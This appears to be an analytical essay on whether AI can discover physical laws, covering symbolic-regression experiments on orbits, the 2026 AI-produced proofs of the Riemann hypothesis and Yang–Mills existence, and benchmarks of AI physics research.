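If T is a planet's orbital period and a is its average distance from the Sun, T/a rises with distance and T/a² falls, so it is natural to try multiplying them. The product, T²/a³, is the same for every planet, which is Kepler's third law. Langley's *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* describes a program from the 1970s that found the law by looking for trends and constants in this way. Newer programs such as PySR, described in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (2023), try huge numbers of formulas, alter and recombine the best ones, and weigh accuracy against length.

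Finding Kepler's law is fairly easy once somebody has chosen the right two variables to compare. *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* reports an experiment in which 14 people received the distances and periods without being told what they were, and four found the law.

A formula that fits the data may also not be a law. *Kozax* (2025) reports that PySR recovered both Kepler's third law and Bode's law from real observations. Bode's law puts the planets beyond Mercury at distances of 0.4 + 0.3 × 2^n astronomical units, where n goes up by one for each planet. As *Why aren't there more AlphaFolds* recounts, the formula predicted a planet between Mars and Jupiter where none was known, and astronomers became excited about it after Uranus was found about where the formula put the next planet after Saturn. They found Ceres in the gap, but Neptune was at 30 astronomical units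 instead of the predicted 39. Most astronomers now think Bode's law was largely a coincidence, even though it was short, fitted the data and made two successful predictions.

### What the search returned

For the main search, Vafa and colleagues trained the network to predict the strength of the force in about 9,000 simulated systems, and then ran PySR on its predictions for others. Newton's law says that F is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. PySR returned a different formula for each of five samples, including these three:

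F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

F ∝ cos(cos(e^m₂))

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance. When the researchers ran the same search on the simpler method's predictions, it found Newton's law all five times.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But they drew the five samples at random from one test set, so if the network had applied a single wrong law, PySR should have found roughly the same formula each time. It seems more likely that the network's predictions followed no short formula, and that PySR returned whichever formula fit each sample best.

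The test may seem unfair because a small planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit, so nobody could work it out from the positions. The researchers had partly dealt with this by scaling the forces in the solar-system test so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which made the masses irrelevant. They also trained a new network on pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose motion reveals both masses. For this network, PySR returned F ∝ m₁/e^r, which weakens with distance but is still wrong.

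### Why good predictions were not enough

The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so every orbit in the training data was a perfect ellipse. A network that continued ellipses could score as well as one that calculated forces, so the data gave no reason to prefer forces. Similarly, the film of the apple gave almost no reason to prefer Einstein to Newton. In the real solar system, Jupiter and Saturn pull each other slightly off their ellipses, which gives astronomers a reason to prefer Newton's law of gravity to perfect ellipses.

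Training for prediction also doesn't reward a network for learning more than the predictions require. Vafa and colleagues found this with the board game Othello too. When they had a network trained on lists of moves reconstruct the board, it often got squares wrong, but its wrong board often had the same legal next moves as the real one.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes of the failure with orbits. One was the use of 7,000 bins to represent positions. A network starts training with no information that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501, and even after 20 billion numbers this one had only a rough internal map of space. Without accurate distances, it could hardly calculate a force that depends on distance. Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead, and added noise to the training positions so that the network would learn to recover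 from small errors. The new network predicted orbits well. It had arrived at Kepler's description of orbits as ellipses, and the researchers could read the dimensions of each ellipse from its internal activity almost perfectly.

They then limited the network to the two most recent positions. Under Newton's laws, for a short time step,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

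A network given only two positions has hardly any curve to continue, so calculating the acceleration becomes the easier way to predict the orbit. The researchers could read the force from this network's activity with an R² of about 0.999, compared with about 0.9 for the network given 100 positions. But the network given 100 positions predicted the orbits better, so choosing between the two on accuracy alone would have favored Kepler's description over Newton's.

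This remedy depends on already knowing a lot about the answer. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they knew that Newton's equation needs two. They also gave every simulated star the same mass. Two positions show how fast a planet is moving but not how strongly its star pulls on it, so the method would not work on the varied stars in the original experiment without more information. The network never produced an equation, and the researchers found the force inside it because they were looking for it.

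Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept the bins and added physical guidance during training. One version also had to report each planet's angular momentum, a measure of its orbital motion that stays constant. The average squared error of its orbits was about a seventh of the unguided network's, although the unguided network's results varied greatly between runs. Another version used positions relative to the star and received extra training on how each planet changes from one moment to the next. It predicted the direction of the force best, averaging 0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.34 for the unguided network. A network whose predicted directions were always 57 degrees off would also score 0.54. The version with the most accurate orbits was worse at keeping angular momentum constant than several less accurate ones.

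Good predictions are surely enough for many purposes, even without understanding. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding* suggests that the public would probably accept them, since it pays for science mainly for its benefits. But such predictions can fail when conditions change. If a spacecraft fires its engine, its old ellipse no longer describes its path, but the force law still applies.

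### Systems that did recover the law

Three years before the Vafa experiment, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues recovered Newton's law of gravitation from 30 years of data on 31 bodies: the Sun, the planets and the larger moons (*Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, 2022). They trained a network to predict accelerations and then ran PySR on the part of it that computed the forces. PySR tested over 100 million formulas, and the best was Newton's. The formula predicted the orbits more accurately than the network it came from. With it, the researchers could also estimate the masses of the bodies to within about 1.6% on average.

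They had built a lot of physics into the network:

- Every pair of bodies exerts a force on each other, and the two forces are equal and opposite.
- A body's acceleration is the total force on it divided by a fixed number, its mass.
- The law is the same everywhere and in every direction.

The method still had to find the values of the masses and how the force depends on mass and distance. That is a real result, and the paper states its assumptions openly. However, the data came from NASA's HORIZONS system, which calculates positions from a physical model fitted to observations, and that model already contains the law of gravity. *Celestial Machine Learning* (2023) has a similar problem. Its program recovered the elliptical orbit of Mars from the Rudolphine tables, which Kepler compiled using his ellipses.

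In *AI-Newton*, Fang, Jian and colleagues (2025) tried to give their system much less to start with. It received 46 simulated experiments with balls, springs and slopes. It could use positions, times, lengths and the operations of algebra and calculus, but had no concept of mass, energy or force. It defined mass by how far a ball stretches a spring, then found conservation of energy, Newton's second law and the law of gravitation. It also found that mass measured by weight equals mass measured by resistance to being moved, which was one of Einstein's clues to general relativity. But the simulations used Newton's equations, in which the two are equal, so the system could hardly have found anything else. People also chose the experiments, and falling balls and stretched springs are very well suited to discovering mechanics.

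Another program, in *Data-driven Progressive Discovery of Physical Laws* (2026), works in stages, as physicists did historically. It finds Kepler's third law, T² = kR³, and the formula for acceleration in a circle, 4π²R/T². Putting the first into the second gives

acceleration = 4π²R ÷ (kR³) = 4π² ÷ (kR²)

which is the inverse-square law. The algebra takes one line, but somebody first has to think of treating an orbit as a problem about acceleration.

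The method also works for less familiar forces. *Recovering Irreducible Three-Body Interactions with Lagrangian Neural Networks* (2026) tested it on three simulated particles whose forces depend on all three positions at once. In two runs, symbolic regression found the right form and estimated one coefficient as 3.02 and 3.01, where the true value is 3. The researchers could tell that the method had worked because, here too, they already knew the answer.

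### Laws that nobody knows yet

The Vafa experiment shows a failure of one kind of training, in which a network sees positions and learns only to predict the next ones. It doesn't show that machines can't find laws. Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three chatbots from 2025, which predicted forces poorly too, but those models are long out of date and nobody had told them that the numbers were forces. Unlike the orbit network, a more capable system could propose several laws, work out where their predictions differ, and request observations of those cases.

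Machine learning has also found a few relationships that researchers didn't already know. Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2023), in *Learning force laws in many-body systems*, studied dusty plasma, a cloud of charged grains floating in ionised gas. Their network learned the forces on the grains from their movements in the laboratory, with an R² above 0.99. As a check, the researchers worked out the grains' masses in two independent ways, and the results agreed. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) describes a new formula, found in a detailed simulation, that predicts the concentration of dark matter from the mass of nearby structures. Both results summarise what happens when many things interact, and neither is a new fundamental law.

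The plasma result also shows the danger of building in the wrong assumption. The forces between the grains are not equal and opposite, because the surrounding gas carries away some of the momentum. Lemos and colleagues built their network to assume equal and opposite forces, so it could not have learned the forces between the grains. Yu and colleagues also built in physical assumptions, but theirs allowed unequal forces.

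Researchers could choose helpful assumptions about gravity and orbits because Newton had already solved the problem. Nobody knows which assumptions would help in finding a theory of quantum gravity. Nearly all the systems described here took positions as inputs, and most of those also took times, but some physicists suspect that space and time are not fundamental and that a deeper theory would have to explain where they come from.

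## The 2026 proofs in mathematics and what they imply for other fields

Mathematicians can often state exactly what would count as a solution long before anyone knows how to find one. In 2026, AI systems became extremely good at problems of this kind and solved some that people had failed to solve for generations. Physicists looking for a theory of quantum gravity can't say in advance exactly what would count as success.

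### Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air flow. For a long time nobody knew whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time, which mathematicians call blowup. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a prize of a million dollars.

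On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that blowup can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which the institute's statement of the problem allows as an answer. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted about progress he had made with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), they were building on a programme that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started. Buckmaster suggested that OpenAI's model might have drawn on his unpublished work, but OpenAI denies this.

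The proof is more about the equations than about water. The equations treat a fluid as continuous, but water consists of molecules, so they stop describing it long before any speed becomes infinite.

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, which have no divisors except 1 and themselves. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann linked their distribution to the zeta function, which for s greater than 1 is the sum

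ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. Riemann hypothesized that all of these other points have real part ½.

If that is true, the primes can't stray far from their expected number. For the numbers up to a trillion, the usual formula gives about 37.6 billion primes, which is only 38,262 away from the true count, as Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026) notes. Nobody can count far enough to find out whether the formula always does this well. But in 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld proved that, if the Riemann hypothesis holds, the error for the numbers up to x (above a few thousand) is always less than

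√x × ln x ÷ 8π

For a trillion this comes to about 1.1 million, so the hypothesis guarantees the prediction to within about 0.003%.

According to *The Riemann Hypothesis and Prime Numbers* (2026), computers had already found more than 103 billion nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function, all with real part ½. A physicist would be happy with a law that had passed that many tests, but mathematicians did not consider this a proof, because the next zero might have a different real part.

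Alpöge worked on the Riemann hypothesis with an unreleased version of Claude from 6 October to 16 November. He released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, rather than as a paper. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) puts the number of files at 175,187. The proof also covers a generalised version of the hypothesis for a wider family of functions. A day later, the non-profit that develops Lean said it had "full confidence" in the proof.

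These two results were among many that AI produced in this period. It also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of computer science. Between September and late November, AI helped to solve hundreds of long-standing problems, according to Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*, and mathematicians had thousands of pages of AI-written proofs to go through.

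Much of this work came out on 6 October, when OpenAI released solutions to 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given its agents. The solved problems came from all over mathematics, and many had stumped experts for decades. Hindustan Times reports in *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) that a solution took, on average, the equivalent of about three hours of reasoning by a publicly available model. In *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the blogger thezvi passes on a count of 90 solutions among the top 500 problems in mathematics, mostly from a single prompt. The agents failed on about nine problems in ten, and OpenAI hasn't published which ones.

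### How a checker turns computing power into proofs

Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had already written a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. When Alpöge released his files, independent tools confirmed that they ended in Mathlib's statement. This matters because a valid Lean proof might prove something slightly different from the theorem named in its title. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it does, but they can do this without reading the proof.

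Checking the proof itself takes little work. A small part of Lean, the kernel, tests each step against basic rules of logic. Lean has had bugs, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written kernels in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them. Even translating an existing proof into Lean has become quick. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Mathematicians had been working on that translation since 2024.

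A cheap and reliable checker makes it worthwhile to try an enormous number of times. Suppose a system has one chance in 1,000 of solving a problem at each attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − 0.999^n

If each attempt at a proof independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being correct, the chance of getting at least one correct proof in 5,000 attempts is more than 99%. About five of the attempts would be correct, and the proof checker Lean could pick them out. A human referee who accepted every correct proof and caught 99% of the wrong ones would still accept about 50 wrong proofs, so only about one accepted proof in eleven would be correct. More attempts wouldn't improve that proportion.

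A checker helps even more if it can test a proof one step at a time. Suppose a proof has 20 steps and the system gets each one right half the time. If it could check only finished proofs, it would need about a million (2^20) attempts on average. If it could check each step before moving on, it would need about two attempts per step, or 40 in all.

This example makes finding a proof look too easy, because it assumes that the system knows which 20 steps to take. Lean can confirm that a step is valid, but a valid step may not help complete the proof. Mathematical skill is mostly the ability to choose promising steps, and a system with no chance of finding the right ones will fail however much computing power it has. Developers can also improve this ability by using Lean during training to reward a model for correct proofs.

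The costs suggest that current models choose well. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi reports that earlier in 2026 OpenAI's model Astra solved ten major open problems using about $2,000 worth of tokens (the units of text a model processes) at public prices. The post also quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying that the company had tried other major problems without success. OpenAI later spent millions of dollars on computing for the Millennium problems, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*.

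The October release also gave some idea of what happens without a checker. Only 127 of the 372 solutions came with Lean code. OpenAI soon withdrew three manuscripts, all from a group without Lean code. A critic complained in *Slopocalypse* that some of the proofs were "just wrong".

This kind of search doesn't have to wait for physical processes, such as the slow experiments that Amodei counts among the limits on discovery. That is why 10,000 agents could do so much in 88 hours.

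### What people understand of the Riemann proof

Nobody could read the Riemann proof when it came out, and Alpöge admitted that he didn't yet understand all of it. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* collects reactions. Brian Conrad of Stanford thought it outrageous to release a proof without fully understanding it, and Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University objected that mathematics is about why things are true, which this proof didn't explain at all. Terence Tao, often called the best living mathematician, compared the work to strip-mining. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes him as saying, "We've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did."

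That was a fair description of 17 million lines of code, but Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, soon shortened it. On 25 November they published a version of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. Alpöge had also mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, but Techno-Science's *Hipótese de Riemann* (2026) reports that he later said this was a joke. He acknowledged that the original code contained a lot of unnecessary material, so its length was a poor guide to how complicated the argument is.

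Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo then explained the basic argument in 15 steps. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) describes a six-page note that Olga Holtz of Berkeley wrote with help from ChatGPT and published on 2 December. She takes a weighted sum over the primes and evaluates it only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on. If its average stays below a certain limit, the Riemann hypothesis must be true, because even one zero in the wrong place would make the sum swing above that limit. Holtz proves this connection but relies on the Lean proof for the hardest part, which is showing that the average stays below the limit.

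Something similar had happened with one of OpenAI's October results, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. The original paper was 49 pages long, and within weeks Radziwiłł said he had condensed the argument to half a page, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*. In early December, International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) cited the Oxford mathematician James Maynard as saying that no human yet fully understood the proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself. Still, with a lot of help from AI, people turned an unreadable file into a usable outline in less than two weeks.

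### Wang's argument that the rest is easier

Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, drew a much broader conclusion in "Superintelligence is Arriving", an essay he posted on 22 November. He thinks the Riemann hypothesis may be the most intellectually demanding problem people have ever devised. He argues that the hardest problems in nearly every other major field are easier, including the one physicists had to solve to build the atomic bomb. If AI can prove the Riemann hypothesis, he reasons, a lack of intelligence can't be what stops it from surpassing people in other fields. The remaining obstacles would be "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". By plumbing, he seems to mean the technical work of connecting a model to the tools and information it needs.

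Wang compares AI's position in the rest of science after the Riemann proof to its position in engineering in December 2024. That month, OpenAI's model o3 began to solve the hardest problems in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students. According to Business Today's *'Superintelligence is...'*, he considers those problems more demanding than the everyday work of engineers and programmers, yet models at the time were not much use as engineers. Over the next two years, developers supplied the missing knowledge and practical skills, and the models became very good at programming and computer security.

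The precedent is a good one, and competition mathematics did prove relevant to real work, whatever anyone said in 2024. But programming resembles mathematics in that attempts are easy to check. A program either passes its tests or fails them, usually within seconds, so a model can make thousands of attempts. The precedent gives us less reason to expect equally fast progress in a field where each attempt takes a month and the result is ambiguous.

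Wang also assumes that problems lie on a single scale of difficulty, so that whoever can solve the hardest can solve the rest. In *Grant Sanderson*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recalls asking Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, whether an AI that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad could do anything a person can. Sanderson expected the gold medal to be just one more benchmark, and Patel now thinks he was right. A problem can be hard for people because the argument is too long to keep in mind, but that length may be much less of an obstacle for a machine.

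Wang's largest concession in the essay is to list experimentation as one of three remaining gaps. For anyone hoping to find the fundamental laws of nature, it could be most of the problem. Proving the Riemann hypothesis required no measurements, so it is very little evidence of how much a machine could discover about nature without them. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* makes this point by ranking fields from deductive to inductive. Theoretical computer science, at the deductive end, has had a similar run of AI results, while physicists need experiments to choose between theories that all work on paper. Wang could reply, as Amodei does, that great intelligence would help to design better experiments, but somebody would still have to build the equipment and wait for the results.

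Other critics focused more on the politics. Common Dreams quotes Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, who agreed with the essay's main point but complained that Wang never suggested Meta should slow down or stop. The cosmologist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein denied that superintelligence was coming and thought the danger was the people who control the technology.

### Wilson's reply: proving a conjecture and creating a theory

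Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning researcher at New York University, challenged Wang's ranking itself, replying that creating calculus or relativity is different from proving a conjecture somebody has already stated. Newton and Leibniz had to invent the concepts needed to state the theorems of calculus, with no formal statement of it to aim at.

A strict proof checker such as Lean would have rejected Newton's calculus, so a machine that kept only what Lean accepts might have discarded it. Newton divided by a tiny quantity and then treated the same quantity as zero, which is not a legitimate step. Mathematicians put calculus on a sound logical footing only in the 19th century, after people had used it successfully for more than a hundred years.

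Checking against observations can go wrong in a similar way. Patel, in *Terence Tao*, points out that Copernicus's model, with the planets moving in circles around the Sun, made less accurate predictions than Ptolemy's, which had the Earth at the centre. A search that rewarded only accuracy would have kept Ptolemy's model. Kepler began with a beautiful but wrong theory that fitted the five regular solids between the planets' orbits. Astronomers took decades to sort the good ideas from the bad.

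Relativity supports Wilson less well. Einstein also had to work out what kind of theory he was looking for, but once he had the equations, he could test them against astronomers' existing measurements of Mercury's orbit. A machine that proposed thousands of theories of gravity in 1915 could have discarded nearly all of them the same way. So proving and creating do differ, but some creations are much easier to check than others.

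Within mathematics, too, proving conjectures is hard to separate from inventing new ideas. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis argues that the profession rewards the wrong thing. He became known for proving a conjecture, but thinks his real achievement was inventing the definitions that made the proof possible. This supports Wilson, since nearly all the AI results of 2026 answered questions that people had already posed. Yet Bessis could tell that one of his definitions was valuable partly because it helped him prove a famous conjecture. A system that tries hard enough to prove such conjectures may have to invent new ideas to do so.

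The Riemann proof seems to contain at least one. Mathematicians long ago proved a version of the hypothesis for function fields, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. One classic proof uses multiplicity, which is how many times a polynomial equals zero at a given point. A polynomial with many zeros of high multiplicity must have a high degree, so a limit on its degree also limits how many such zeros it can have. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of multiplicity.

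Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes the corresponding idea in Rubinstein's account of the new proof, which constructs objects that are highly divisible but can't be very large. These properties conflict. With ordinary numbers, for example, a whole number divisible by 1,000 is either zero or at least 1,000 in size. Alpöge says he steered the work towards the right setting and that Claude then found the substitute for multiplicity, a long chain of theta lifts (operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another). He expects this step to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

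Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, but he was also giving up credit for the most famous proof in mathematics. If his account is right, Claude made creative use of tools that people had invented, namely theta lifts and the function-field argument. The long chain that connects them to the primes is new. That is well beyond routine deduction but some way short of founding a subject like calculus.

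Wilson is therefore right that the 2026 proofs don't show a machine creating a new theory from scratch. But they are weaker evidence that machines can't do it, especially as predictions about the limits of AI in mathematics have gone out of date so quickly. In August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said that the Riemann hypothesis was no closer to a solution than it had been a week earlier. In October, Tao suggested that people and AI together might prove it by 2050, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, but Alpöge and Claude had already started working on it.

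## Theoretical physics in 2026: solved calculations and untested quantum gravity

Theoretical physicists spend much of their time on calculations, which, like theorems, are either right or wrong. In 2026 AI models became about as good at these calculations as the best human experts. But no AI has yet discovered a new fundamental law, and in quantum gravity, where physicists most want one, nobody has an experiment that could confirm it.

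### Fifty unpublished problems

In spring 2026, Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, gave an AI model a problem he had solved but never published, so the model couldn't have memorised the answer. Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that the model got it wrong but came closer than Raju expected. Raju and his colleagues then asked other experts for problems of the same kind.

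*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting test of 50 problems. The team wanted the hardest problems the contributors could find, provided that the answers were easy to check but hard to guess or look up. Some contributors took results from their notes, but more often they altered a problem from one of their recent papers until the old answer was no help. One problem is to work out roughly when information starts to leak out of a black string, a stretched-out relative of a black hole. It changes the published calculation from five dimensions to four. The solver has to find the paper, adapt its equations and write a program that handles the points where they break down. One physicist who wrote the paper needed about a day. The team estimates that the few other experts who could have done it would have needed several days.

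The researchers graded only the final answers. When the natural answer was a formula, they supplied a value for each quantity in it, added some irrelevant values, and asked for a number. That way they didn't need a second AI to judge whether two formulas were equivalent. The agents could write programs and search the web, and had eight hours for most problems.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems for $116, or under $3 each. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which anyone can download, solved 27. Without the web, Astra and Opus still solved 46 each, although many of the problems depend on formulas from specialist papers, so both have apparently memorised much of the literature. Each agent tried each problem only once, so a gap of two or three problems means little. Some contributors had used AI tools to work out their answers, so the team can't rule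 out that a few answers had leaked.

Astra initially scored nearly 90%. According to Kagan-Kans, the team showed it the experts' solutions to the problems it had missed and asked where it had gone wrong. Astra replied that the mistakes were in the experts' solutions, and it was right about all but one. Roughly one in ten of the experts' answers therefore contained an error. Andreas Karch of the University of Texas, who had written one of them, now sends Astra one of his old papers every day.

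No model solved the remaining problem, which gives a curve and asks for an equation that would produce it. The intended solution also depends on a play on words in the question, so the failure is only weak evidence that these models can't go from a curve to an equation, as Kepler and Newton did.

The team tries to explain why AI agents had made no breakthroughs in theoretical physics despite calculating so well. Calculation comes late in the process, after somebody has built a theory, chosen a question to ask of it, and turned that question into something people or machines can calculate. When a problem is too hard, a good researcher switches to an easier one that is just as interesting, and Chandra and colleagues find that current agents are bad at this. When asked to propose their own problems, the agents focus on details that a physicist would find dull. The team acknowledges that it can't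 quantify these impressions and says they aren't predictions.

The skill was also very new. In September leading models solved about 60% of the problems, and a month later Astra solved nearly all of them. Few breakthroughs in physics are made within a month, so the lack of any by October is weak evidence of what the same models could do in a year or two.

### Whole research projects

*FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) measures some of the skills that come before and after the calculation. Its 56 tasks come from 42 physicists, and each is based on research that the contributing physicist had personally done. The original projects took about 270 days on average. An agent gets a short brief, like one a supervisor might give a student, that doesn't specify a method. It then has up to ten hours to read the literature, plan and carry out the research, and submit numerical results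 and a paper.

To pass, an agent has to get all the numbers right and meet every essential requirement on a list written by the physicist who set the task. Another AI checks the paper and the agent's working against the list. The team tested 22 models in 26 configurations, with three attempts at each task. The best configuration, which used Claude Opus 5.5, passed 46 of its 168 attempts, or 27%. Astra, which scored almost perfectly on the 50 calculations, passed 23%.

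The marking is strict. Opus got all the numbers right in 46% of its attempts, but about two in five of those attempts failed on the essential requirements alone. Physicists reviewed 168 of Astra's attempts, run at a slightly lower setting, and found nine more that should have passed, which raised the total from 25 to 34. The scores don't compare AI with people, because a human physicist would also be very unlikely to finish a 270-day project in ten hours. Scores are rising quickly. Claude Opus 5, the version before Opus 5.5, passed under 10%.

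Astra rarely failed for lack of physics knowledge. The reviewers found careless reasoning in 48% of its failed attempts and poor judgement about what mattered in 34%. In one typical mistake, an agent checks its result with a method that relies on the same wrong assumption, so the check always succeeds. People make this mistake too, but in most of physics an experiment eventually exposes it. Quantum gravity lacks such experiments, so a theorist working on it, human or machine, could keep a wrong assumption about spacetime for a whole career.

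### What it means for a theory to exist

The most famous AI result in physics that autumn was a proof. In 1954 Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills published a type of theory in which the particles that carry a force also exert that force on one another, unlike photons, which carry the electromagnetic force. Physicists later based their theories of the strong and weak nuclear forces on this idea. The predictions closely match experiments, but for seventy years nobody could prove that the equations define a consistent mathematical object.

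The difficulty is that a field has a value at every point of space, and quantum theory makes those values fluctuate at every scale, so adding up the fluctuations gives infinite answers. Physicists often avoid this by replacing space and time with a grid of points in a large box, where every quantity is finite and a computer can calculate it. To prove that the theory exists, a mathematician has to show that the answers approach definite limits as the grid becomes infinitely fine and the box infinitely large, and that these limits obey the axioms of a quantum field theory. The Columbia mathematician Peter Woit points out in his post *Formalization of QFT?* that people don't even agree on what those axioms should be.

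The limit also has to be the right theory, not just a consistent one. Woit mentions that for the simplest kind of field, mathematicians have proved that the same procedure in four dimensions produces only particles that never affect each other.

On 26 October OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved existence for Yang–Mills theory in four dimensions. The company left the release of the proof to a committee of five outside physicists, chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross. On 10 November the committee confirmed the result after checking that about a million lines of Lean code proved the announced theorem. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) later explained in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that OpenAI's first formal theorem was "a bit too weak" to show that the theory was Yang–Mills, so they had to devise stronger tests, which the submission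 passed. They also found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited earlier work.

Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University did much of that earlier work, developing the techniques in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, told Mint in *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* that ten people like Balaban would have solved the problem by the 1990s. As with the Riemann proof, nobody, including the committee, understood the whole argument when it came out.

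Existence is only part of the Millennium Prize problem. The other part is the mass gap. Suppose you list every energy that the theory allows, starting with empty space at zero. The theory has a mass gap if there is some amount Δ, greater than zero, such that nothing has an energy between 0 and Δ. The lightest possible particle then has a mass of

m = Δ ÷ c²

Light has no gap, because a photon can have as little energy as you like. Gluons, which carry the strong force, also look massless in the equations, but physicists expect them to clump together into particles that have mass. This would help explain why the strong force hardly reaches beyond the atomic nucleus, while light crosses the universe.

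Computer simulations on grids strongly support the gap, as the journalist 최, in *양-밀스 방정식이 뭐기에?*, notes, but there is no proof. The usual approximation can't provide one. Physicists write a quantity as a series in powers of g, the strength of the force, and calculate the first few terms. But they expect the gap to depend on g roughly as

e^(−k/g²)

where k is a positive constant. Every term in the power series of this function around g = 0 is exactly zero, so the approximation gives no gap however many terms you calculate. The gap also depends on how the force behaves over large distances, where it is strong and hard to control. Witten sees no groundwork like Balaban's for this part and guesses that a proof is "pretty far off". Given what happened to such guesses about the Riemann hypothesis, it would be unwise to rely on this one.

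Woit denies that OpenAI has solved even the existence part of the prize problem. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he quotes the official statement, which excludes "weak-existence (compactness)" unless the solver also establishes further properties of the theory. A compactness argument proves that at least one limit exists, but not that there is only one. For example, the sequence 1, −1, 1, −1, … never settles down, but because its terms stay within bounds, you can always pick out some that do. The odd terms give the limit 1 and the even terms give −1. According to Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim*, OpenAI states in its paper that it doesn't prove the limit for an infinitely large box to be unique.

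OpenAI proved that a quantum Yang–Mills theory exists, but Woit makes a good case that the prize requires more. Arthur Jaffe, who wrote the official problem statement with Witten, sits on the committee that accepted the proof, so he at least thinks the result is important. Woit has a stronger objection to another part of the announcement, in which OpenAI described a "unified completion of the Standard Model", the accepted theory of particles. He writes in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that this construction has no Higgs field, which gives many particles their mass in the Standard Model.

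None of this added a law of nature. Physicists had confirmed Yang–Mills theory in accelerators decades earlier, and Witten doubts that the proof will change how they work. Two results on black holes that Anthropic announced on 17 November did not add one either. In the first, Claude finished a calculation that people had set out in 2003 and abandoned as too laborious. Stephen Hawking and Don Page had found in 1983 that hot gas in a certain type of universe can turn into a black hole at a critical temperature. Claude showed that this change is sudden in the matching quantum theory. In the second, Claude found an exact limit on how heavy the lightest black hole can be in a universe with two dimensions of space. 虎嗅网's *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026), an essay on a Chinese business site, says Anthropic acknowledged that neither result directly describes our universe.

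### Why gravity and quantum theory need reconciling

In quantum theory, an object can be in a superposition, a state in which it has no single position until something measures it. Einstein's equations relate the curvature of spacetime to the location of matter, so they have no rule for the curvature around a heavy ball in a superposition of two places.

Gravity may respond to the average of an object's possible positions, in which case a ball equally likely to be on the left or the right would pull things towards the middle, where nobody ever finds it. In 1981 Page and C. D. Geilker used radioactive decays to decide where to put some lead balls, then measured their pull with a torsion balance like Cavendish's. The balance turned towards the place where the balls were. This refutes the averaging idea only if the balls were ever in both places at once, and physicists still argue about whether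 they were.

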